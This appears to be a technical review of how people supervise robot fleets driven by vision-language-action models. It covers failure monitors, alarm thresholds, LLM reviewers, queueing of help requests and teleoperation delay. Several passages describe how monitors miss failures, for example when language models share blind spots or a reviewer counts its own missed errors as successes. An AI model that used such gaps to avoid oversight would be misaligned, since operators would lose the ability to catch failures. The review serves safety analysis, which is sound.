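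To test whether SAFE was faster than a person, annotators watched recordings of the failed episodes and marked when they would have stepped in. If the arm froze or kept missing its grasp, they waited a few seconds or a few attempts first. In simulation, SAFE often raised the alarm before the annotators would have stepped in. With π0-FAST, it flagged about 40% of failures after the first step, when nothing could have visibly gone wrong. It had probably detected a difficult starting layout. A warning that early would help a person who approves tasks, because they could move the bottle before the arm starts. On the real arm, the published examples show alarms after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, which an attentive packer would also have seen.

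Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, suspected that failure detectors learn to recognize the aftermath of a failure, such as a bottle already on the floor. They trained theirs only on the part of each episode before the failure, which improved its score for early detection on new tasks by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. Their detector also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, which is more useful than a red light to a person called over from another job.

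### Comparison with successful runs

A monitor can also learn from successful runs alone and treat large departures from them as faults. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalizing flow, a network whose reversible steps turn complicated patterns of movement into a simple bell curve. Because the steps are reversible, the network can calculate how likely any movement would be in a successful run. Other software outlines the relevant objects in each video frame, and RC-NF gives their movements a higher score the less likely they are, given the task and the robot's own position.

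RC-NF needs 86.7 milliseconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, including 50 to outline the objects. In the experiments from the 1980s, people took between 250 and 530 milliseconds on average to respond to an obviously wrong movement. Comparing these figures overstates RC-NF's speed advantage, because its figure covers only the computing for one image, whereas people's response times were measured from when the arm moved. A bottle may have to slip for several frames before its path looks unlikely.

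In simulation, RC-NF had an average AUC of 93% on three kinds of fault: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and an arm that headed for the wrong compartment. The evidence from real robots is much more limited. An arm running π0 had to put a ball in a drawer, and RC-NF responded when the drawer closed or someone moved the ball. Zhou and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rate for these trials. RC-NF uses a separate code for each task it has learned, so a new task would presumably need new demonstrations.

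*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares attention instead of movement, where attention means how much each part of the camera image influences the VLA's next action. OGAM adds up the attention for the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. It then compares the pattern over time with a recording of a successful run. Successful runs can differ in speed, so dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses the recording to fit. OGAM stops the robot if attention departs from the recorded sequence or never reaches its end. It ignores the first two seconds and acts only on deviations that last three seconds, so it can't stop the robot in the first five seconds.

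The researchers tested OGAM in a simulated kitchen with four VLAs, giving each 130 reworded instructions. The table shows these results beside those from the chair trial. OGAM's times are medians and the others are averages.

| Monitor | Robot and policy | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Real, chair pushing | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | Real, chair pushing | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s, plus its reply time |
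| OGAM | Simulated, OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OGAM | Simulated, OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| OGAM | Simulated, UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| OGAM | Simulated, π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

In most of the failures that OGAM missed, the VLA attended to the right object but the gripper narrowly failed to grasp it. In some of the false stops, the robot's attention moved to the target a second earlier than in the recording, and the episode would have succeeded without the stop.

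Darwish and colleagues also ran other monitors under the same stopping rule. A STAC-style monitor caught between 82% and 93% of failures on the three policies that produce chunks. A SAFE-style detector caught between 73% and 100% on all four policies, including every OpenVLA-OFT failure. No mechanism was best in every case. OGAM looks the most promising for the drain cleaner in the grocery order, because it measures attention on an object that nobody named. STAC would probably miss the mistake, since a robot can pack the wrong bottle without changing its plan.

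### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors set their threshold with conformal prediction. Suppose engineers record 19 successful episodes and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If the next successful episode happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a one in 20 (5%) chance of ranking first and triggering a false alarm. This method works whatever the score measures. In general, for n episodes and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the episodes' highest scores. With only ten episodes, the number available for the chair trial, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9%.

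The argument holds only if the old and new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. New packaging, a different lamp over the bin or an update to the VLA can break that condition. The usual guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to successful runs under familiar conditions.

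False alarms often exceed the target rate when researchers change the conditions. SAFE's false alarms exceeded it on new tasks in three of five benchmarks. Agia and colleagues varied the size of a box that simulated robots had to close. Monitors that compared camera images with familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful episode, because they flagged anything unfamiliar as a failure. STAC raised an alarm in about 7% of successful episodes.

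Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and missed failures, so their method needs recordings of failures as well as successes. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs for which they could certify a threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier methods. Despite this improvement, a site manager who relied on the limit could still find it exceeded more often than not.

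Another remedy is to vary the conditions a monitor learns from. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration episodes, which improved on SAFE in simulation and on a real arm. With π0 on the real arm, however, the improved detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of the share of failures it catches and the share of its alarms that are correct) of 0.54. Calling every episode a failure would have scored 0.73, because well over half the episodes in that test failed. The method also prepares a monitor only for changes that someone anticipated.

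Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a monitor wait for more evidence before it warns a person. OGAM does this with its three-second rule, and the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. The wait leaves the person less time to respond.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 2% of a robot's episodes fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 episodes there are 20 failures, and the monitor catches 18. There are also 980 successes, and 49 of them set off an alarm. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or about 27%. The general formula is

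share of alarms that are real = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

where f is the share of episodes that fail, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Episodes that fail | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 episodes | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many tests | 5% | 475 | 95% |
| 2% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
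| 0.2% | 5% | 52 | 3.5% |

A monitor's alarms are less likely to be real when the robot rarely fails. This effect is hard to see in published tests because they contain so many failures. When OGAM monitored OpenVLA, 58 of its 61 alarms (95%) were real, because the policy failed more than half the time. If the policy failed in only 2% of episodes, and OGAM still caught the same share of failures and raised false alarms in the same share of successful episodes, only 27% of its alarms would be real.

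At 200 picks an hour, the monitor in the 2% example would interrupt a packer about 107 times in an eight-hour shift, and 78 of those alarms would be false. People who hear many false alarms start to answer late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. A packer who did the same and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones would answer about five of the 18 real alarms in 1,000 episodes. The packer would then respond to only 24% of failures, although the monitor detects 90%. Glancing at the arm before deciding should help the packer notice a dropped bottle, but it would help much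 less when the robot has picked the wrong bottle.

The students weren't supervising robots, and direct evidence from people who do is scarce. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a robot while sorting objects into classes, and found it hard to divide their attention. Software that had learned to predict when help would be useful sent fewer alerts than a fixed threshold did, and performance improved. It makes sense to base alerts on whether help would be useful, because a packer can't do much about a fault that the robot will fix by itself in two seconds. In the system described in *ARMADA* (2025), a failure detector calls an idle operator to a struggling robot, so each false alarm also makes an operator unavailable to other robots.

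### The instructions that no policy followed

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on what people ask the robot to do. Before testing OGAM, Darwish and colleagues checked how the four VLAs handled new instructions. They combined phrases from the benchmark, such as "put … on …", with the objects in one kitchen scene, which gave 234 candidate instructions. They cut these to 90 using pairwise combinatorial testing, a software engineering method, while still covering every pairing of an action with an object or a destination. Three were already benchmark tasks, which left 87. A language model labelled 24 of these feasible, 62 infeasible and one hazardous. A human reviewer who had not seen its labels gave the same label to 74 of the 87.

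All four VLAs had completed all ten of the benchmark's standard instructions. None of them completed any of the 24 feasible new ones.

In 43 of the 87 episodes, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of following the instruction. When an instruction mentioned the plate, it tended to reach for the bowl, as in the training task "put the bowl on the plate". In 13 episodes, it created hazards that nobody had asked for, including tipping over a wine bottle and leaving a stove on.

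The result shows how narrow these models were. Each had been fine-tuned on this benchmark, and the objects always started in the same positions. A commercial model trained on thousands of kinds of item may do much better. But this kind of failure would be hard for a supervisor to notice in any workplace, because a packer who hadn't read the instruction would see the robot doing a familiar task.

All 87 episodes failed, and OGAM rejected every one. This doesn't show that it can tell a good response to a new instruction from a bad one, because a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar instruction would have done equally well. A site could benefit more from a check before the arm moves. In OGAM's design, a language model first converts each request into a standard form, such as "move(wine, wine rack)", and turns down unsafe or impossible requests. Software could also require a person's approval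 before the robot attempts any combination it has never completed.

### A large model as the first supervisor

A general-purpose model can correct a robot's plan as well as raise an alarm. *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, October 2026) pairs π0.5 with GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model that reviews the robot's recent movements and its next planned chunk of actions, and can approve the plan or correct it. On four simulated tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded about 32% of the time. An earlier system in which GPT-6 Astra reviewed every chunk succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes.

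Reviewing every chunk is slow, so FastHarness uses the record of past reviews to decide how often to review. It divides a task into stages, such as approaching and grasping, and counts how often the reviewer has judged each stage a success. It then sets the review frequency from a cautious estimate of the stage's reliability. After two successes and no errors, for example, it schedules a review of every third chunk. An unfamiliar scene or a resemblance to a past error triggers a review at once, and the robot never moves for more than 4.8 seconds without one. With this schedule, 63 of 65 episodes succeeded. The reviewer clearly made an unreliable policy far more useful, but the earlier system was tested in only 20 episodes, too few to show that FastHarness is more reliable.

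The average episode took 85.5 minutes at first and 52 minutes in the last five episodes of each task. The tasks allow between 20 and 44 seconds of robot movement, so nearly all of that time was waiting. The reviewer accounted for 82% of the total time in the clothes-folding task and 90% in the bottle-disposal task. In one episode the robot dropped a bottle, and recovering it took eight minutes but required only two seconds of movement. The bottle was simulated and stayed in place while the reviewer worked, whereas a conveyor belt would have carried a real one away.

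The reviewer also missed a failed fold in one clothes-folding episode, where it carried out 20 reviews and never began a correction. Each review may have been right about the movement it examined, because a series of acceptable movements can still end in a bad fold. FastHarness's schedule could make such errors worse because it relies on the reviewer's own verdicts. A mistake that the reviewer approves counts as a success, and the robot then gets fewer reviews at that stage.

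### What is left for the person

No person supervised the robot in FastHarness, and the simulator determined which episodes had succeeded. In a warehouse, someone would have to decide what counts as success, which tasks the robot may attempt, and what happens when the reviewer's corrections fail. The packer would still need an emergency stop, because a safety function must have a known failure rate, and none of these monitors has one.

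Someone would also have to check the reviewer. If one in 200 of its approvals were wrong, a person who looked at 100 approved episodes chosen at random would have only a 39% chance of seeing a mistake. They would need to look at about 600 for a 95% chance. People do such tedious work badly, so it makes sense to give part of it to an instrument that works differently from a camera, such as a scale under the tote to detect a missing bottle or a barcode reader to detect a wrong one.

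When a person finds a failure that the monitor missed, they can try to trace it to its source. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines monitoring with a method that links successes and failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them. A person could then remove a misleading demonstration and retrain the model, which would help every robot that later uses it.

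### Whether more monitors help

Using several monitors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of failures and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of failures get past both. If they miss the same failures, the second one adds nothing. Detectors like SAFE and OGAM depend on the VLA's internal activity, and a reviewer may see the same camera images as the VLA, so a bottle hidden behind the gripper could be hidden from all of them.

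Monitors that use models from different companies may still miss the same fault. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 on three simulated faults. All three models were fairly good at detecting open grippers and slipping objects, with AUC scores of 86% to 91%. When the arm moved towards the wrong compartment, they scored between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing, so adding the second and third models as backups for the first would have helped almost nothing. RC-NF, which tracks positions, scored 97% on this fault. The models may have overlooked where the arm was going because their instructions told them to concentrate on the quality of the movement, and newer models may do better.

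Extra monitors also add false alarms if each can call a person on its own. Suppose a second monitor raises detection from 90% to 99% but doubles the false alarm rate to 10%. If 2% of episodes fail, only 17% of alarms would be real.

Alternatively, a large model could check each alarm before it reaches the packer. If the model recognised 90% of real alarms and dismissed 90% of false ones, the packer would get about 34 alarms per shift instead of 107, and 77% of them would be real. However, the packer would not be warned of about six failures per shift, up from three. Checking would also delay the real alarms, and a delay of 14 seconds matters when a jar is sliding off a shelf, though not when a parcel is in the wrong tote.

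A fast monitor could pause the arm while the slower model or the packer works out what went wrong. At 14 seconds per alarm, the 107 pauses would take up about 25 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable if the robot can pause safely with its load.

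## Models and experiments on one person supervising many robots

A company saves more on staff if one person supervises ten or twenty robots and helps whichever one needs it. Whether this works depends largely on what happens to a robot while it waits for help.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise before performance stops improving. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* calculates it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on the robot before leaving it alone again.

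fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a picking robot works alone for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out is 30. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a similar formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They replaced neglect time with the time a robot stays active after a command, because people often redirected robots that could have carried on alone. Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets with 18 robots. They competed for cash prizes because some earlier paid volunteers had not really tried. Olsen and Wood measured the average number of robots each person kept moving.

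| How the robot handles obstacles | Maze with 35% obstacles | Maze with 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, lower-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first one | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby ones | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

A limit of about eight robots per person is a poor basis for staffing a warehouse. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) credits Olsen and Wood with finding a plateau of about eight robots, but the original paper reports no such result. Olsen and Wood only assumed a plateau between 4 and 12 to show how many trials it would take to find one, then chose a method that took less work. The averages they measured range from 0.9, for simple robots moving fast, to 9.1. In an online game run by Becker and colleagues, where a single command moved every robot, players pushed an object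 through a maze fastest with about 130 robots.

### What the formula leaves out

Interaction time is fixed in the formula, but it probably grows with the fleet. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two should take longer with more robots. In one test, faster robots needed attention more often, so people kept fewer of them going (1.6 on average instead of 4.4). The estimated effort per robot also fell, by 28%, as expected if part of that effort had gone into keeping track of the others.

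The formula also leaves out the time robots spend waiting for help. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes the average demand on a person's attention from simultaneous demands, which create bottlenecks. A supervisor with spare time over a shift can still face three stalled robots at once. The formula leaves out urgency too, so an arm that cannot find a bottle counts the same as an arm that is pushing a jar off a shelf.

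### A queue of twenty robots

Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 picking robots, and each needs one minute of help every 30 minutes. The supervisor spends 20 of every 30 minutes helping, or 67% of the time. According to the fan-out formula, the supervisor could take on ten more robots.

Calls for help don't arrive at even intervals, however. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model for a single server, here the supervisor. If a is the average number of calls per minute and s is the number the supervisor can deal with per minute, the average wait before help begins is

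wait = a / (s × (s − a))

Twenty robots make 20/30 = 0.67 calls a minute, and the supervisor can handle one a minute. The average wait is therefore 0.67 / (1 × 0.33) = 2 minutes.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0.5 minutes |
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The fan-out of these robots is 30, which is also the number at which the supervisor can no longer keep up. To keep waits short, a site has to assign each supervisor well under 30 robots.

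The model assumes that calls come at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Most jobs are assumed to be short and a few long, with an average of one minute, and the supervisor takes calls in order and has no other work. If every job took exactly one minute, the average wait would be one minute instead of two. In the model, a stalled robot can also keep making new calls, which a real one can't do. Correcting this alone reduces the average wait to about 1.3 minutes.

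Other omissions make the model's predicted waits too short. If the supervisor needs an extra 15 seconds per call to work out what the robot was doing, the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 6.25 minutes. False alarms, which the model also leaves out, lengthen the queue too.

### Stalled robots and moving hazards

In the model, an average of two of the 20 robots are stalled at any moment, either waiting for help or getting it, so the site loses 10% of its capacity. A manager can compare that loss with the cost of a second supervisor. A stalled robot does no further damage while it waits, because an arm stopped over a bin is in the same state two minutes later.

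An average wait of two minutes is too long when someone's hand is in the path of a fast gripper. Moving urgent calls to the front of the queue doesn't solve the problem, because even if such calls are rare, they still wait about 40 seconds on average while the supervisor finishes the current job. A supervisor who interrupts that job immediately still has to find the right robot on a screen and understand what it is doing, so only the robot's safety controller can act in time.

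Some hazards develop over minutes, such as a jar that moves a little closer to the edge with each failed grasp. For these, the site needs to know how many calls wait longer than the time available:

share of calls that wait longer than t minutes = (a / s) × e^(−(s − a) × t)

With 20 robots, the average wait is two minutes, but about 13% of calls wait more than five. If the jar would fall after five minutes, the supervisor would be too late in those cases. If a runtime monitor can safely pause the arm when it raises the alarm, the robot stalls instead and can wait for the supervisor.

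### When many robots fail together

The assumption that calls are independent is especially doubtful for robots that share a VLA. Suppose a company updates the policy on all 20 robots overnight, and the new version cannot handle a type of carton that arrives the next morning. All 20 robots stop within a minute. The supervisor helps them one at a time, taking one minute each, so the last robot waits 19 minutes and the average wait is 9.5 minutes. If this happens once a month, it hardly changes the supervisor's average workload, so a staffing plan based on averages would not account for it.

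The robots may also fail again soon after getting help. If each now works for only three minutes between calls for help, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, falls from 30 to four, and the other 16 robots stand idle. Helping them one at a time is then a waste of time. The supervisor needs the authority to stop the whole fleet from taking new work and a quick way to restore the previous policy.

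Stalled robots attract the supervisor's attention. If the update instead made all 20 robots put the wrong item in the tote, none of them would request help, and the supervisor might think they were working well.

### Choosing which robot to help

When several robots need help at once, software can decide which one comes first. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 people supervised four simulated robots in a video game, where each robot had to cross three rooms full of hazards. Participants could take over any robot, and a small neural network learned from their choices to score how much each robot needed help. They then supervised 12 robots, sometimes choosing for themselves and sometimes letting the software switch them to the robot with the highest score. The robots performed significantly better when the software chose.

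The software had to learn from comparisons between robots, because when someone helps robot A, it shows only that A seemed to need help more than robot B. Robot B may have needed help too. In a separate test with a simulated user, software trained on this principle picked the same robot as the user 79% of the time. The figure was 32% for software that learned only to distinguish situations where the user had stepped in from situations where the user had not.

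Participants found the robots easier to guide when the software chose the robot for them. They also felt more successful, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after they saw their scores. In a pilot, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, which people tended to find confusing. The researchers also tried the method on real hardware, with one of them as the only user and at most three small wheeled robots.

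Software trained this way learns supervisors' blind spots along with their judgement. If supervisors don't notice when an arm smoothly packs the wrong bottle, and so never step in, the software will learn that such an arm doesn't need help.

Human help can also provide training data. Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods by Hoque and colleagues (2023), allocates a few people among many robots that learn from the help they get. Hoque and colleagues propose judging such methods by return on human effort, which is roughly the robots' total reward divided by the amount of human help they use. Suppose a fleet packs 900 boxes with 60 minutes of help under one method, and 800 boxes with 40 minutes under another. The second method scores higher, at 20 boxes per minute of help rather than 15, although the fleet packs 100 fewer boxes. The measure makes sense when people's time is the scarcest resource.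 However, an injury lowers the score only if the reward includes a penalty for injuries.

A site may also have to decide who should help when a robot fails. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) studied 20 people in pairs. In each pair, one person worked at a screen and the other wore an augmented-reality headset near the robot. The robot collected medicines from shelves while both people solved Sudoku puzzles, which stood in for their main job. The researchers occasionally staged a failure, such as a hidden item or a box too large for the gripper.

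Software estimated each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness from how they had handled earlier failures. It then chose a helper based on these estimates, the urgency of the failure and how much each person had already helped. Compared with choosing at random, this reduced the total time the robot spent waiting for a solution from 312.7 to 257.6 seconds per trial. The share of failures that the pair solved within the time limit rose from 69% to 85%, and people solved Sudokus at the same rate as before.

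On-site helpers met the time limit almost every time under both methods. Remote helpers met it 40.5% of the time when helpers were chosen at random and 55% when the software chose them, which suggests that the software was better at giving them problems they could solve. Sending every problem to the on-site helper might have met the time limit more often, but in a warehouse it would keep interrupting a packer. Random choice is an easy method to beat. Each pair also had only one robot, so the experiment doesn't show how well the software would handle a queue. The experiment relied on a fixed list of failures, and the researchers had specified in advance what each one required, but a VLA may fail in ways that nobody has listed.

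### A trial with 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a trial with up to 96 two-armed robots running π0, the VLA used in several of the monitor tests. People first taught the policy each task through demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised without further demonstrations or corrections, and their successful attempts became training data. Training focused on the parts of those attempts that most resembled the moments before a failure.

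| Task | Robots in training | Success before practice | Success after practice | Success with a person driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Each percentage comes from 120 attempts. The researchers tested the policies on two robots that were not used to collect the training data. For comparison, six people drove the robots by remote control. On phone packaging, the best operator succeeded in 95% of attempts and the worst in 25%, so handing a robot over to a person doesn't guarantee a better result.

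After practice, the packaging policy failed twice in 120 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%. The 96 robots made about 24 attempts a minute during training. At that pace, the lower rate would produce a failure about every eight minutes and the higher rate one about every 40 seconds. If each failure took a minute to fix, one person could easily keep up at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

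The packaging run lasted nearly seven hours, not counting lunch. A fault interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average, or about one fault per robot every 35 hours. The fleet lost 1.3% of its robot time to faults. The faults counted were breakdowns in hardware, computers or networks, such as a lost connection or a flat battery, and did not include a robot dropping a charger or closing the box badly. The low percentage therefore shows how well the system coped with breakdowns, not how often the robots made mistakes.

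The control software restarted a failed robot's program while the other robots kept working. Yu and colleagues estimate that the robots would have completed 14% fewer attempts if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes.

Some faults affected several robots at once. Robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of each other when a computer ran out of memory, and they did not return before the run ended. Training could also make a shared policy worse. When only eight robots practised, phone packaging success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, which raised the failure rate by 40%. If an update increased calls from the 20 picking robots by the same proportion, their supervisor would be busy 93% of the time and the average wait would rise from 2 to 14 minutes.

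Success rates varied among robots running the shared policy. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most. A supervisor might do better to have a technician inspect robots like 6 and 7 than to keep answering their requests for help.

### What the operators still did

The operators judged whether each of the 9,834 attempts in the packaging run had succeeded, put the objects back for the next attempt, watched for safety problems, and dealt with broken hardware. All 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

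On average, 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment outside the lunch break. About one of the other 31 was idle because of a fault. The rest were between attempts, often while someone reset the objects, so routine human work probably limited the fleet much more than breakdowns did.

Yu and colleagues don't say how many operators took part in the trial, so the ratio of robots to people is unknown. If judging an attempt and resetting the objects took 30 seconds, 24 attempts a minute would keep 12 people fully occupied, or one for every eight robots. They would have no time for repairs or safety monitoring. A warehouse might need fewer people, because nobody has to unpack one order before the next arrives, but a person or an automated system would still have to check the results.

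In the earlier stage, while people were still correcting the robots, a larger fleet did not always raise the success rate. On stool assembly, success fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16. Yu and colleagues suggest that results from this kind of training may have stopped improving because people have limited capacity to monitor and correct the robots, though the training data also changed as the fleet grew.

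### Supervising for productivity and for safety

The number of robots one person can keep working is a very poor guide to how many they can supervise safely. Slow responses reduce output when the goal is productivity, but even one slow response may lead to an injury when the goal is to prevent harm.

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) describe a series of outdoor search missions, twelve of which lasted half an hour each and used three or four robots. In six of the twelve, an operator inside a building could direct the robots, and in the other six the robots explored by themselves. The robots found 90 of 96 hidden objects with an operator's direction and 81 without it.

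Besides the one person supervising all the robots, each robot had its own safety observer, who followed it with an emergency stop, so a mission with four robots needed five people. The observers stopped one robot before it could fall from a steep ramp and another after it had pulled on temporary fencing. The missions therefore don't show that one person can manage four robots alone.

The operators could not also have done the observers' job. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a robot's report of a new object while directing the robots, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they only had to review reports. Nobody had told them to hurry, and a report of an object is less urgent than a robot about to fall. Both operators were experts with about 100 hours of experience.

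Yu and colleagues don't report how many hazards the operators in the 96-robot trial saw, missed or stopped in time, so the trial doesn't settle the safety question. A company's staffing ratio, such as Waymo's for its driverless cars, is similarly hard to interpret without knowing what the staff are responsible for. Twenty robots per person may be reasonable for the picking robots in the example if each robot's safety controller can protect people without the supervisor's help. A supervisor can't safely oversee even one robot if the site relies on them to notice someone stepping in front of a fast arm.

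## Experiments on controlling a robot from a distance

In the queueing example, each robot that needed help got one minute of a supervisor's time. When the supervisor works in another building, part of that minute passes before the robot does anything.

### The steps of a takeover

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes how a remote operator takes over a driverless vehicle. The vehicle alerts the operator while bringing itself to a low-risk state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes control. After handing control back, the operator can keep watching the vehicle until they disconnect.

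Taking over a robot arm requires an extra step, because the operator's controls have to match the arm's posture. Many operators use a leader arm, a copy of the robot's arm that they move by hand. If the leader arm is stretched out while the robot's arm is folded, the robot may lunge forward as soon as control switches. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), the leader arm follows the robot's posture while the policy is running, so the two match when the operator takes over. The system in *HARMONI* (2025) confirms that they match before it gives the operator control. Other systems copy only changes in the operator's hand position, which makes matching unnecessary, but operators have to pause and reposition their hands whenever they run out of room.

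| Step | Measured time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.8 s into the attempt | STAC, the monitor on the chair-pushing robot |
| Opening the view | Not timed | |
| Understanding the scene | 0.1 to 1.0 s to find an object outside the central view | Fang and colleagues |
| | 1 min 43 s to look at a robot's report | Robinson and colleagues' search missions |
| Matching the controls | Not timed | |
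| Acting | 11 to 20 s to find and recover a dropped object | Fang and colleagues |
| Handing back | Not timed | |

In the experiments on understanding and acting, the operators were already at their controls, so a site would have to time the earlier steps itself. In *SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), ten people steered a humanoid using different camera views. When the robot dropped something it was carrying, recovery took an average of 11 seconds with a wide, steady view and 20 seconds with a conventional first-person view. Each person practised the same task many times, so an operator called to an unfamiliar robot would probably need longer.

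Someone near the robot can speed up the start of an intervention. In *HELP* (2026), a floor operator watches several robots and presses a key on a Bluetooth keyboard to stop a robot's policy from controlling it. A second person then controls the robot using virtual reality (VR). The floor operator has to notice the problem but doesn't have to know how to fix it.

Software can also decide when to call the operator, though not yet reliably. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a program that switches control of an arm between a remote operator and a VLA. In an offline test, the program predicted only two of the seven switches an expert had made, though a prediction had to be very close to the expert's timing to count.

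### Delay, and why operators move and wait

The delay that an operator experiences runs from moving the controls to seeing the result. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, adds it up as follows:

total delay = sending the command + processing it + response of the slowest body part needed + returning the video

The network causes only some of the delay in controlling a robot from a distance. *Maniformer* reports that some filters that smooth the robot's motion take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but make the movement lag by more than 200 milliseconds. *ExtremControl* (2026) estimates from published videos that the total delay of ten earlier humanoid systems ranged from about 178 to over 700 milliseconds.

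Suppose the round trip takes 300 milliseconds and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, the speed limit that *HARMONI* sets to give its operator time to react. The operator sees the robot where it was 150 milliseconds ago, and any command takes another 150 milliseconds to arrive. In that time the robot moves 15 centimetres, even if the operator responds instantly. With the 0.53-second average response from Sugimoto's experiment, it moves about 41 centimetres before it starts to brake.

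Steering by an old picture also causes overshoot. The operator sees the gripper short of the bottle and keeps pushing, although the gripper has already arrived. They then reverse, and may overshoot in the other direction. Operators can avoid this by making a small movement, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. Participants also used it in the early trials of *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, and the researchers had to impose a pace on them to suppress it.

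Moving and waiting is accurate but slow, because each wait costs at least one round trip:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

In Maniformer's experiment, operators moved a simulated gripper to a two-centimetre target at a given angle, with ten trials per condition. They took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds. In both delayed conditions, the extra time was between 60 and 65 times the added delay. Operators must have spent some of that time overshooting and correcting, since few people would stop 60 times to wait out the delay. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little benefit.

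Other tasks are more or less sensitive to delay:

| Task | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a ping-pong ball with a humanoid | 50 → 200 ms in total | Success fell from 80% to 20% |
| Stacking cubes with the same humanoid | 50 → 200 ms in total | Time rose from 7.6 to 10.1 s |
| Fitting a sample into a slot | 1 → 2 s round trip | Success fell from 90% to 65% |
| Steering a guidewire through model arteries | 15 → 300 ms each way | 30 of 32 attempts succeeded at both |

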